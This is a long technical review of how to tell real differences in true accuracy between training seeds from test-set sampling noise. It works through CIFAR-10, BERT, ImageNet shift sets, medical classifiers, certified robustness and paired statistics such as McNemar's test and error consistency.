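Estimates on ordinary test sets are a useful comparison for those on shifted data. Jordan estimated the excess for two training lengths on CIFAR-10 and for two sizes of BERT on MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. All standard deviations are in percentage points. The independent-errors figures for BERT are calculated from the other two columns.

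| Recipe | Runs | Observed | Independent errors | Excess | Variance ratio $V/D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 60,000 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 60,000 | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.033 | 1.06 |
| BERT-base on MRPC | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| BERT-large on MRPC | 1,000 | 2.24 | 0.83 | 2.08 | 7.3 |

As expected, the CIFAR-10 rows show that barely trained networks differ in true accuracy by about half a point, while fully trained ones hardly differ. With longer training, the variance that sampling noise does not explain falls by a factor of about 250 and makes up only a twentieth of the variance observed among the fully trained networks.

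That remaining twentieth is probably real. With 60,000 runs, chance moves the variance ratio by only about 0.006 either way, so 1.06 is far outside what independent errors would give. A significance test would give a tiny p-value and reject the idea that these runs are equally good, but a true spread of 0.033 points is too small for almost anyone to care about. With this many runs, the size of the excess is much more informative than the p-value.

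The BERT rows show that the raw spread can be misleading. BERT-large has about 8 times the observed variance of BERT-base but about 100 times the excess variance. Their independent-errors figures are almost equal. BERT-base's spread of 0.80 points comes mainly from the small size of the MRPC test set, which has only 1,725 examples.

This matters for the common advice from Dodge and colleagues (2020) to fine-tune many times and keep the run with the best validation score. MRPC has a separate validation set of 407 examples, which allows a direct check. For BERT-base, Jordan found that the top 15% of seeds on the validation set scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set. The excess estimate predicts about 0.04 points, and the difference is well within chance for 150 runs. For BERT-large, validation and test scores were clearly correlated, so keeping the best run does find better models.

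The BERT-base figure of 0.21 is uncertain. With 1,000 runs, the variance ratio has a standard error of about 0.045, so a ratio of 1.07 is roughly 1.6 standard errors above 1. The true excess could plausibly be zero or 0.3 points.

A similar problem affects Jordan's experiment on learning rates, which set the size of training steps. Doubling the rate from 0.5 to 1.0 raised the CIFAR-10 spread from 0.148 to 0.168 points, which Jordan reports as a fivefold increase in excess variance. The estimator can thus detect a change that is barely visible in the raw spread. But each setting had only 1,000 runs, and at the lower rate the standard error of the excess variance is about as large as the estimate. It is therefore fairly believable that the excess variance increased, but much less believable that it increased fivefold.

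Two other studies tested unshifted data with fewer runs. D'Amour and colleagues applied their permutation test to ordinary ImageNet photographs and got p-values of 0.20 for 50 ResNet-50 networks and 0.47 for 30 BiT networks, a larger pretrained type. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT ten times and found a spread of 0.24 points on MNLI, against 0.18 expected from independent errors. A ratio that large would occur by chance about one time in 15.

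These studies can rule out a large excess on ordinary test data, but none of their results show that the excess is zero. Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet runs had a spread of 0.118 points and an estimated excess of 0.034, a variance ratio of 1.09. If the 50 ResNet-50 networks had the same ratio, a test at the 5% level would detect the excess only about one time in eight.

### Too few runs

The estimator is unbiased with as few as two runs, but an estimate from only two is nearly useless. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), which estimates the variance of model scores under repeated cross-validation, also needs at least two independent repetitions and notes that the number of independent seeds ultimately limits the precision. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which examines benchmarks for networks that break a language model's internal activity into simpler features, gives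 three seeds as the minimum for splitting up a variance and warns that the resulting shares are imprecise.

If errors are independent and the runs equally good, the variance ratio will still exceed 3.0 about one time in 20 with three runs. The corresponding value is 1.9 with 10 runs and 1.24 with 100. Larger test sets help by shrinking $D$, so that the same true difference between runs gives a larger ratio, but they don't change these values.

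For models that sample their answers, Wang points out that the standard deviation of a few total scores measures sampling noise inaccurately, and recommends using the individual questions instead. That works when answers are sampled independently on each question, because the covariances are then zero and $D$ is the whole variance. But retraining can change many answers together. In that case the researcher wants to measure the covariances, and can estimate them precisely only with more runs.

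Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained three Greek-language runs that are a good test case. The runs differed only in the order of the training data and the starting values of the small added weights that fine-tuning adjusts. Computing $D$ would require each run's individual answers, but subtracting the larger binomial baseline instead gives a lower bound on the estimate, apart from small chance fluctuations.

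The observed standard deviation is 4.4 points and the binomial standard deviation is 1.4, so the excess is at least $\sqrt{4.4^2 - 1.4^2}$, or 4.2 points. Sampling noise barely changes this estimate, but having only three runs makes it very uncertain. If true accuracies are normally distributed, a 95% interval for their standard deviation extends from about 1.8 points to more than 25, which is too wide to predict how far the next run will land from these three.

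### Negative estimates

The estimate of excess variance, $V - D$, can be negative even though a true variance cannot. It is negative for two of the test sets Zhou and colleagues studied. On SNLI, another language-inference test set, they found a spread of 0.11 points, where independent errors would give 0.13. On the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, they found 0.13 points, where independent errors would give 0.15. Their tables show positive values of 0.06 and 0.09 for these results because they list the square root of the absolute covariance.

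Neither result is unusual. With ten equally good runs and independent errors, a ratio as low as the one on SNLI occurs about 30% of the time. When the true excess is zero, the estimate is negative slightly more than half the time.

*Memory or a Clock?* reports negative variance estimates as zero, a common convention that is reasonable for a single result. Averaging these values over many test sets gives a result that is too high, because the convention discards errors in only one direction. It is safer to average the raw variance estimates, including the negative ones, and take the square root at the end.

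Runs can behave very differently and still have no excess variance in accuracy. Suppose half the runs answer "yes" to every doubtful question and the other half answer "no". If "yes" is correct for half of these questions and "no" for the other half, every run has the same accuracy. Pairs of questions with the same correct answer have positive covariance, pairs with different correct answers have negative covariance, and the two cancel. An estimate of zero excess variance would be correct here, but it would not show that the runs learned the same thing.

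### Examples that are not independent draws

The proof that the estimator is unbiased assumes the test examples are drawn independently from the underlying distribution. If the test set contains groups of near-identical examples, it has more pairs of such examples than independent draws would produce. A run tends to get both examples in such a pair right or both wrong, and the estimator counts this as a difference in true accuracy between runs.

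Duplicating every CIFAR-10 test image shows how large the effect can be. Each run's accuracy stays the same, so the spread for fully trained networks is still 0.149 points. But the test set now appears to have 20,000 examples, which halves the independent-errors variance and raises the estimated excess from 0.033 points to 0.108. Cochran's Q and the permutation test fail in the same way. The split-half check also fails if copies of an image land in different halves, but keeping each group in one half fixes this.

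## What the estimates show on shifted image and clinical test sets

Runs of the same training recipe usually differ more in true accuracy on shifted images than on ordinary test data. The evidence is strong for general image classifiers, although many of the differences are small. It is much weaker for the medical classifiers researchers have tested.

### ImageNet networks on drawings and unusual photographs

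Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, varying only the seed. Their mean accuracy on the ordinary validation set was 71.0%. He estimated the excess on that set and on four others. The last column below shows the typical gap in true accuracy between the best and worst of 50 runs, assuming true accuracies are normally distributed.

| Test set | Contents | Excess standard deviation | Expected gap among 50 runs |
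|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Ordinary photographs | 0.034 points | 0.15 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | A new sample meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.32 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual settings and positions | 0.179 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions | 0.181 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings | 0.257 | 1.16 |

The estimated excess variance is twice as large on ImageNet-V2 as on the validation set, but this is weak evidence of a difference. ImageNet-V2 has a fifth as many images, so its sampling noise is larger, and both estimates are less than two standard errors above zero.

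On the three shifted sets, by contrast, the networks do differ. Each excess variance would be at least four standard errors above zero even if sampling noise were as large as possible for sets of their size (roughly 18,500 to 50,000 images). However, a standard deviation of 0.18 points is probably too small to matter for most purposes.

Jordan says the reason for the extra variance is unknown, but he sees support for a theory that Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024. They analysed logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. If a feature never appears in the training data, training leaves the weights that respond to it near their random starting values. Those weights have no effect until the feature appears in a test image, and then each run responds to it differently.

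The theory predicts more variance on drawings than on new photographs of the familiar kind, and Jordan's variance estimate is 13 times as large for the drawings. He concludes that the theory is directly true for neural networks. That conclusion seems too strong, because other explanations would predict the same ordering and the factor of 13 comes from dividing by the shaky ImageNet-V2 estimate.

### Corrupted photographs

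The spreads on artificially damaged images are much larger. D'Amour and colleagues tested their 50 ResNet-50 and 30 BiT networks on ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as pixelation and motion blur to the ImageNet validation photographs. The results below are for the most severe of the five corruption levels. Standard deviations are in percentage points, and the binomial figures assume 50,000 images.

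| Test | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | Binomial | BiT accuracy | Spread | Binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 75.9% | 0.11 | 0.19 | 86.2% | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 | 0.18 | 55.5% | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 0.13 | 46.2% | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 0.13 | 51.5% | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 0.22 | 72.3% | 0.2 | 0.20 |

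On pixelated images, the ResNet-50 spread is 13 times the binomial figure. That figure already overstates the sampling noise, so nearly all of the spread reflects real differences in accuracy between runs. Among 50 such networks, the best and worst would typically be about 11 points apart, on a test where the average network scores under 20%. On brightness, the spread exceeds the binomial figure by much less, and for BiT the rounded spread is no larger than that figure.

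D'Amour and Heller (2021) say in their summary for a general audience, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, that performance on some of these tests varied by "orders of magnitude more" than on standard data. The ResNet-50 spread on pixelated images is about 22 times the spread on clean ones, which is only a little over one order of magnitude. The plural "orders" fits the variance, which is nearly 500 times as large.

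Pretraining on 300 million images did not reliably make BiT's runs more alike. Their spread was smaller than ResNet-50's on pixelation but larger on contrast. The 30 BiT networks used three ways of setting the starting weights for fine-tuning, with ten networks for each, so some of their spread may come from that choice and not from the seed.

### A real difference below the binomial baseline

ObjectNet is the best example of why the choice of baseline matters. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and those classes contain about 18,500 ObjectNet photographs. ResNet-50 had a mean accuracy of 25.9% on them, so the binomial standard deviation is

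$$\sqrt{\frac{0.259 \times 0.741}{18{,}500}} = 0.0032$$

or 0.32 points. The observed spread was only 0.2. Anyone who compared the two numbers would conclude that sampling noise was more than enough to explain the differences between runs.

On ObjectNet, training runs differ by more than test-set sampling noise would usually produce, but on ordinary ImageNet photographs they do not. D'Amour and colleagues report permutation-test p-values of 0.002 for ResNet-50 and 0.000 (rounded) for BiT on ObjectNet, compared with 0.20 and 0.47 on ImageNet.

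These results are compatible because most of the binomial variance comes from photographs that are easy or hard for every run. The p-value also confirms that the test shuffled answers within each photograph, since shuffling them all together would have brought it close to 1.

We can also estimate the size of the effect from the p-value. With 50 runs, a p-value of 0.002 corresponds to an observed variance about 1.7 times the independent-errors baseline. About 40% of the variance is therefore excess, so the standard deviation of true accuracy is roughly 0.13 points. Because the published spread is rounded to one decimal place, anything from 0.10 to 0.16 would fit. The estimate is close to Jordan's 0.179 for a smaller network on the same kind of images.

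The ResNet-50 networks differ only slightly in true accuracy on ObjectNet. Among 50 of them, the best and worst would be about 0.6 points apart. The BiT networks differ more from one another. Their mean accuracy was 52.0%, with a spread of 0.5 points compared with the 0.37 expected from binomial sampling noise, so the spread in their true accuracy is probably at least 0.3 points.

Two runs of the same network also disagree on a larger share of images in ObjectNet than in ImageNet. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 50.9% of the ObjectNet images and 24.5% of the ImageNet images from the same 113 classes. For two BiT runs, the figures were 25.3% and 9.4%. On the whole ImageNet validation set, which includes other classes, disagreement was 16.0% for ResNet-50 and 6.4% for BiT. Such disagreement need not affect accuracy. ResNet-50 mislabels about three quarters of ObjectNet, and if one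 run calls a kettle a helmet and another calls it a vase, both are wrong.

### Can clean accuracy identify the good runs?

D'Amour and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.22 between ordinary accuracy and ObjectNet accuracy for ResNet-50, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.47. On the ImageNet-C corruptions, every interval for the correlation with clean accuracy included zero. A developer therefore can't count on the run with the best validation score to be the most accurate on shifted data.

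It is tempting to read this as evidence that the two kinds of accuracy are unrelated. But noise in either score weakens a correlation. By Jordan's estimates for ResNet-18, only about 8% of the variance in clean ImageNet accuracy reflects true accuracy. The share for ResNet-50 on ObjectNet is about 40%, as calculated above. If the noise on the two tests is unrelated, then even networks whose true accuracies matched perfectly would show a correlation of only about

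$$\sqrt{0.08 \times 0.40} = 0.18$$

The interval from −0.06 to 0.47 contains both 0 and 0.18, so 50 runs can't distinguish a perfect relationship from none at all.

Jordan's 1,000 runs are more informative. Clean accuracy had a correlation below 0.1 with accuracy on each of the three shifted sets. For ImageNet-Sketch, a perfect relationship should have produced a correlation of at least 0.2, so the true accuracies are probably only loosely related. But the 8% figure is uncertain, and a lower value would reduce the correlation expected from a perfect relationship. Either way, the validation score contains too little signal for a developer to pick out the runs that do well on drawings.

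BiT is an exception. Its correlation on ObjectNet was 0.47, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71, even though the permutation test found no sign of real differences on clean images. This may be because one of the three ways of setting the starting weights produced slightly better networks on both tests.

### A new retinal camera

Small test sets are also a problem in the medical results. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random starting weights for fine-tuning. The shifted test set had 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, while the standard test set had 3,712 from familiar cameras.

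The measure was AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more between runs on the new camera. To check whether the smaller sample explained this, D'Amour and colleagues compared the two standard deviations with a z-test. They estimated the standard errors with the jackknife, which recalculates a statistic leaving out one observation at a time. The result was $z = 2.47$, with a one-sided p-value of 0.007.

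As described, the z-test does not rule out sample size as the explanation, because it checks whether the two spreads are equal. If the ten networks are equally good on both cameras and their errors are independent, the spread on 287 images should still be about $\sqrt{3712/287} = 3.6$ times the spread on 3,712.

The difference in sample size alone would typically produce a z between 2 and 3, and the reported value is 2.47. This range comes from dividing the expected difference between the two spreads by its standard error. With ten runs, the standard error of a standard deviation is roughly a quarter to a third of its value. The calculation is rough because the noise in AUC depends on how many diseased and healthy eyes each set contains. Even so, it makes the p-value only weak evidence that anything besides sample size caused the spreads to differ.

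D'Amour and colleagues also plotted the calibration of two of the networks, meaning how well the predicted probabilities of disease matched the actual rates. The two plots were nearly identical for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the new one. This is a more direct sign that the seed changed how a network handles the new images, but the plots cover only one of 45 possible pairs, and a typical pair may differ less.

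A fairer comparison would be to draw many random sets of 287 photographs from the standard test set and count how often their spread matched the spread on the new camera's photographs.

### Skin types

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to classify skin conditions from photographs and measured accuracy separately for each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which grades skin by its colour and its response to sunlight. They then shuffled the skin-type labels among the images to create random groups of the same sizes as the real ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the random group's accuracy varied between networks at least as much as the real group's.

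| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

The spread looked larger for skin types II and IV than for the whole test set. Group size is enough to explain the type II result. It explains the type IV result less well, but a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence after four tests. If skin type made no difference, at least one of four independent tests would give a p-value that low about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these p-values exploratory.

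D'Amour and Heller note that laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated the skin types from photographs, and that some of the labels may be wrong. Random labelling errors would mix the skin-type groups, which would tend to hide a real difference.

Even a small real difference between seeds could matter in a medical device, because it may determine which patients the device works badly for. These data don't establish how large the difference is. Given the type IV result, it would be sensible to test more patients with type IV skin.

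### Certified robustness

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports the largest spreads of any recent seed study, but on a different measure, certified robustness. A network is certifiably robust on an image if a program can prove that no change to the pixels, up to a fixed size $\epsilon$, would alter the network's answer. The study used ten small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten trained to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. It tried to certify each network on 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

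The MNIST networks had a standard deviation of 0.057 points in accuracy and 28.9 points in certified robustness at $\epsilon = 0.007$. (The study also reports the 28.8 quoted earlier.) This difference is partly due to the stopping rule, which ended training as soon as a network reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set and so kept the accuracies close together while leaving robustness free to vary.

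Sampling noise can't account for 28.9 points, because the binomial standard deviation with 100 images is at most 5 points. But the result is very sensitive to the choice of $\epsilon$. Average certified robustness fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. If a change of seed moved the point at which certification fails by 0.001 either way, it would produce roughly the observed spread. The networks could therefore be fairly similar and still get very different scores, much as a small change near a decision threshold could produce the spread on HANS.

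The study also compared each network's score on the first 50 images with its score on the other 50. Across the tested values of $\epsilon$, the correlations ranged from 0.966 to 0.989 for MNIST and from 0.311 to 0.834 for Mars. The study concludes that a seed that happens to score well on one set of images may not score well on new data.

With ten networks and 50 images in each half, that conclusion is hard to support. The lowest correlation, 0.311, has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. Even if 0.311 were accurate, it would not mean that the networks are equally robust. A half-test correlation of $r$ implies that a share $2r/(1+r)$ of the variance on the full test comes from real differences between networks, because doubling the number of images halves the noise variance. Here that share is 47%, so the observed spread of 5.9 points at this $\epsilon$ implies a true spread of about 4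 points. More test images would make it easier to identify the robust networks.

Both halves came from the same unshifted test set, so these correlations don't measure how robustness carries over to a new kind of image.

### Spreads in newer models

Most seed studies from 2025 and 2026 report only a few runs and their raw spread, and don't estimate sampling noise separately. They still give a sense of scale.

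In medical imaging, *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) trained two types of network, with three seeds each, to classify images from swallowed capsule cameras, and tested them on three datasets. It measured performance by macro-F1, the average across classes of a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The standard deviations between seeds were 0.006 to 0.012. For one of the networks, mean macro-F1 was 0.312 on one dataset and 0.190 on another, a difference about ten times as large as a typical difference between seeds.

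*Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) found that sensitivity to the seed depended heavily on the model. It fine-tuned four chest X-ray models with three new seeds and scored them by AUC on 3,000 images. Two of the models had standard deviations of 0.001 or less, while the most sensitive, CheXWorld, had 0.014. CheXWorld's figure excludes its original run, which scored 0.616, compared with an average of 0.579 for the three repeats. Including it raises the standard deviation to about 0.022. Three repeats are evidently too few for a stable estimate, even for a model known to be sensitive.

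Results on ImageNet-R do not always measure performance under distribution shift. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.38 points on ImageNet-R over three seeds, at about 85% accuracy. But it uses a fixed split of ImageNet-R, which suggests that the networks were trained on one part of the set and tested on another. If so, these results are in-distribution and not comparable to Jordan's 0.181.

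For language models, the pattern is less clear on individual tasks than in the averages. *Sherpa* found a larger spread on its shifted tasks taken together, but its most variable single task was in-distribution, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, compared with 2.7 to 4.0 for the three shifted tasks. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* found that the standard deviation for one probe under its largest shift fell from 0.10 on a single dataset to 0.05 for the average over three. Independent variation on each dataset would give about 0.06, so the average is steadier mainly because random variation cancels out. Someone who uses the probe on only one kind of data still faces the larger standard deviation.

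A large, real difference between runs can also reflect something other than the skill the test is supposed to measure. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that one of their three Greek-language runs, which scored nearly 8 points below the others, had left out the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a failure to follow the answer format, which would be much easier to fix than poor reasoning. Their benchmark is largely a translation of English tests, so it is not strictly a shifted test set.

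### When is a real difference large enough to matter?

We can judge the size of a spread by how much it would mislead someone comparing two recipes. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) do this for medical imaging in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*. They suppose that a researcher trains each recipe once and declares the higher scorer better. They add the seed variances of the two recipes, $\delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2$, to the usual sampling variance of the gap between the scores.

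If both recipes have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, the gap between them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.4 points. One recipe then has to lead by $1.645 \times 1.4 = 2.3$ points for the chance of ranking them wrongly to fall below 5%, even with an unlimited test set. With finite test sets, the required lead was more than 3 points in simulations by Sanchez and colleagues.

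The same calculation puts the image results on a common scale. Again with an unlimited test set and one run of each recipe, the required lead would be:

| Test | Standard deviation of true accuracy | Required lead |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary ImageNet | 0.034 points | 0.08 points |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-50, pixelated ImageNet | 2.4 | 5.6 |

By this standard, the seed is irrelevant to almost any comparison on ordinary ImageNet photographs. But a different seed could reverse a close result on drawings, or a seemingly decisive one on heavily pixelated images.

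The value of 1 point that Sanchez and colleagues use for medical imaging is probably too high for large test sets. They took it from published spreads of 0.002 to 0.024, measured on test sets of 16 to 188 cases. Those spreads already include sampling noise, so adding them to the sampling variance counts some of the noise twice. Only the excess variance should be added. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates come from small datasets and may overstate the risk of false claims on larger ones. They also expect that seeds could still matter a good deal for particular patient groups, even where the overall spread is small.

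## Comparing runs example by example

Many seed studies publish only a total score for each run, which leaves readers no good way to separate noise from real differences. Adding the *discordance rate*, $d$, would usually be enough. This is the share of examples that one of two runs gets right and the other gets wrong, and it gives the sampling noise directly. Those examples are also a starting point for studying whether the two runs learned the same thing.

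### From discordance to sampling noise

Take an example that a share $p_i$ of runs get right. With probability $p_i(1-p_i)$, the first of two independent runs gets it right and the second gets it wrong. The reverse is equally likely. Averaged over the test set, the discordance rate is therefore

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i 2p_i(1-p_i)$$

The independent-errors baseline is $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$, which is the same sum divided by $2n$. So the noise variance is simply

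$$\frac{d}{2n}$$

This version needs no correction for a small number of runs, because a pair always consists of two different runs. In the invented table of three runs and eight examples, the three pairs split on 2, 4 and 4 examples. The average is 3.33 out of 8, so $d = 0.417$. Dividing $d$ by 16 gives 0.026, the same baseline as before.

For the 100 BERT runs, McCoy and colleagues report that two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 MNLI examples, on average. They disagreed on the other 6.9%. The discordance rate may be lower than that, because MNLI has three labels and two runs can pick different wrong ones. The noise is therefore at most

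$$\sqrt{\frac{0.069}{2 \times 9815}} = 0.0019$$

or 0.19 points. The binomial baseline was 0.37 points, so at least three quarters of the binomial variance has nothing to do with differences between runs. All 100 runs got 6,526 of the examples right and all 100 got another 526 wrong, which leaves only 2,763 on which one run could beat another. Just 8 examples split the runs exactly in half.

The actual spread appears somewhat larger than 0.19. McCoy and colleagues report the standard deviation only as 0.00, rounded to two decimals, but their best and worst runs differed by 1.2 points. For 100 normally distributed scores, that gap suggests a standard deviation of about 0.24.

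This changes the conclusion for MNLI. The runs probably do differ slightly, although the binomial baseline gave no sign of it. Under the smaller baseline, 100 equally good runs would typically span about 0.9 points and would reach 1.2 only a few percent of the time. The implied excess spread is $\sqrt{0.24^2 - 0.19^2}$, or roughly 0.15 points. That estimate depends on two extreme runs and some rounding, so it isn't strong evidence by itself, but the ten BERT runs of Zhou and colleagues had almost the same observed and expected spreads as these runs.

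### Do these two runs differ in accuracy?

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the discordant examples. Examples that both runs get right, or both get wrong, cancel out of the accuracy gap. Let $b$ be the number that only run A gets right and $c$ the number that only run B gets right. If the runs have the same true accuracy, each discordant example is equally likely to favour either run, so $b$ behaves like the number of heads in $b + c$ coin flips. The gap in standard errors is

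$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

and its square equals Cochran's Q for two runs. With few discordant examples it is better to calculate the coin-flip probability exactly. These hypothetical pairs of runs, each on 1,000 examples, show why the accuracies alone don't settle the matter:

| Only A right | Only B right | Accuracy gap | Discordance rate | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2 points | 2% | 0.000002 |
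| 60 | 40 | 2 points | 10% | 0.06 |
| 160 | 140 | 2 points | 30% | 0.27 |
| 150 | 150 | none | 30% | 1 |

A 2-point gap is overwhelming evidence of a real difference in the top row but could easily be chance in the third. In the bottom row, the runs have equal accuracy but split on 300 examples, close to the 320 expected if both score 80% and their errors are unrelated. McNemar's test finds no difference between these runs because, like the excess variance, it detects only differences in accuracy.

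Published accuracies are sometimes enough to bound the result of a paired comparison. Two of the three Greek-language runs that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained scored 76.4% and 68.7% on the same 1,000 questions, so they made 236 and 313 errors. At most 549 questions can be discordant. Since the gap is 77 questions, the runs are at least $77/\sqrt{549}$, or 3.3, standard errors apart, however their errors overlap. They almost certainly differ in true accuracy on questions of this kind, even allowing for this being the most extreme of three pairs.

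That allowance becomes much larger with many runs. The best and worst of 100 equally good runs are typically 5 standard deviations apart. The standard error of a gap between two runs is $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation of one, so these two runs are about 3.5 standard errors apart. McNemar's test would give a p-value near 0.0004 for this difference, even though it is due to chance alone. The test is valid for two runs picked before anyone has seen the scores. Cochran's Q is the right test for a whole group.

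### Chance-corrected agreement

A low discordance rate can simply reflect high accuracy. Two runs that are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of examples. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, remove this chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's ratings. They call the result *error consistency*:

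$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of examples that both runs get right or both get wrong, which is $1 - d$. The share expected by chance is $c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. The chance-corrected agreement would be 0 if the runs' errors were unrelated, and it is 1 if the runs fail on exactly the same examples.

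For runs with the same accuracy $p$, the formula simplifies to

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}$$

The fraction is the independent-errors baseline divided by the binomial baseline, so $\kappa$ is the share of the binomial variance that comes from examples being hard or easy for every run. $\kappa$ is about 0.6 for Jordan's fully trained CIFAR-10 networks and at least 0.74 for the BERT runs on MNLI.

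Two networks can have a high $\kappa$ without working in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to quicksort and mergesort, which always return the same list but get there by different steps. They tested sixteen ImageNet networks against one another and against people, mostly on altered images such as line drawings, silhouettes and objects with the wrong texture. The highest $\kappa$, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in design and differ greatly in depth. If networks that different share most of their errors, shared errors between two seeds of one recipe are weak evidence of a shared solution. Some images may just be hard for anything trained on ImageNet.

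They also claim that zero consistency implies different strategies, which seems too strong. A HANS run that gets every subject-object swap wrong has $\kappa = 0$ with every other run, whatever it learned, because its errors don't vary from sentence to sentence. Unequal accuracies cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose one run gets 20% of the swaps right and another gets 50% right, including all those the first got right. The runs may rank the sentences identically and differ only in their threshold for predicting "entailment". Yet $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.7 and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.5, so $\kappa$ is only 0.4.

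Looking at the scores behind the answers would help here. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023), Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues trained 100 small networks to separate two CIFAR-10 classes. For each image, they recorded the network's score for one class minus its score for the other. Two of the runs had similar accuracy and similar agreement with the rest of the group, but one had many more differences near zero, where a small change would flip the answer.

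Their method compares the overall distribution of scores, so it could miss that two runs are confident about different images. For the HANS runs, it would be more informative to plot one run's score for each sentence against another run's score for the same sentence. If the points lie close to a rising line, the runs rank the sentences alike and a different cut-off explains the accuracy gap.

### How uncertain is kappa?

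Kappa is estimated from a finite test set, and its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for two runs with equal accuracy and unrelated errors. On the 160 images in Geirhos and colleagues' line-drawing test, chance alone can produce values up to about 0.15 in either direction. On their 1,280 images with conflicting shape and texture, it can produce values up to about 0.05 in either direction. The average kappa on that second test was 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people, and 0.331 between one person and another. A value of 0.068 from a single comparison would be barely outside the range expected from chance.

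Geirhos and colleagues find the chance range by simulating answers from pairs of independent observers 100,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the kappas. They had to simulate it partly because the interval Cohen proposed in 1960 is wrong. Statisticians published a correction in 1969, but Geirhos and colleagues found the faulty version still in use in influential publications.

A chance range can only show whether $\kappa$ differs from zero. Comparing two kappas, such as those for the same pair of runs on ordinary and shifted data, requires a confidence interval for each. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, compute these intervals with a bootstrap, which recalculates kappa on many resampled versions of the test set, and derive significance tests from it. They point out that researchers had been ranking networks on noisy kappas without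 such intervals. For kappas like those of the BERT runs on MNLI, the standard error would be about 0.01 with 9,815 examples and 0.05 with 300.

Klein and colleagues also relate error consistency to the probability that one classifier copies the other's response. In the simplest version, run B copies whether run A is right with probability $q$, and otherwise is right or wrong independently of A, with the same accuracy as A. Then the two match with probability $q + (1-q)c_{\text{exp}}$, and substituting this into the formula for $\kappa$ gives $\kappa = q$. We would therefore expect a kappa of 0.74 if B copied A on 74% of examples and was independent of A on the rest.

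### Can disagreement stand in for error?

Measuring discordance requires labels to show which run was right, but measuring plain disagreement requires only the two runs' predictions. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2021 that for calibrated runs, the rate at which two runs disagree equals their error rate, so one could use disagreement to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data.

Suppose a share $q_k$ of runs choose label $k$ for each example in a group. If the runs are calibrated, a share $q_k$ of those examples have label $k$. A random run then correctly chooses $k$ with probability $q_k \times q_k$, and two random runs both choose $k$ with the same probability. Summed over the labels, these probabilities give the accuracy and the agreement rate, which are therefore equal, so the error rate and the disagreement rate are equal too. With two labels, disagreement and discordance are the same, and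 the noise variance $d/(2n)$ becomes Jordan's $\text{error}/(2n)$.

Estimating error from disagreement depends on calibration, which runs lack when they make the same mistakes. The BERT runs disagree on 6.9% of MNLI but get about 16% wrong, so disagreement would understate their error by more than half even on ordinary test data. McCoy and colleagues think that some of the 526 examples every run got wrong are mislabeled, which would account for part of the gap. The estimate can be much further off on shifted data. Average accuracy on the HANS passives is 1%, so two runs can disagree on at most about 2% of those sentences on average, and someone without the labels would estimate an accuracy of 98% or more.

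The passives are an extreme case, but errors in this direction are probably common. A shift that misleads every run in the same way raises their error rate without raising disagreement between them. On ObjectNet, for example, two ResNet-50 runs disagree on about half the images, but each mislabels about three quarters. Checking whether calibration still holds after the shift requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure the error rate directly.

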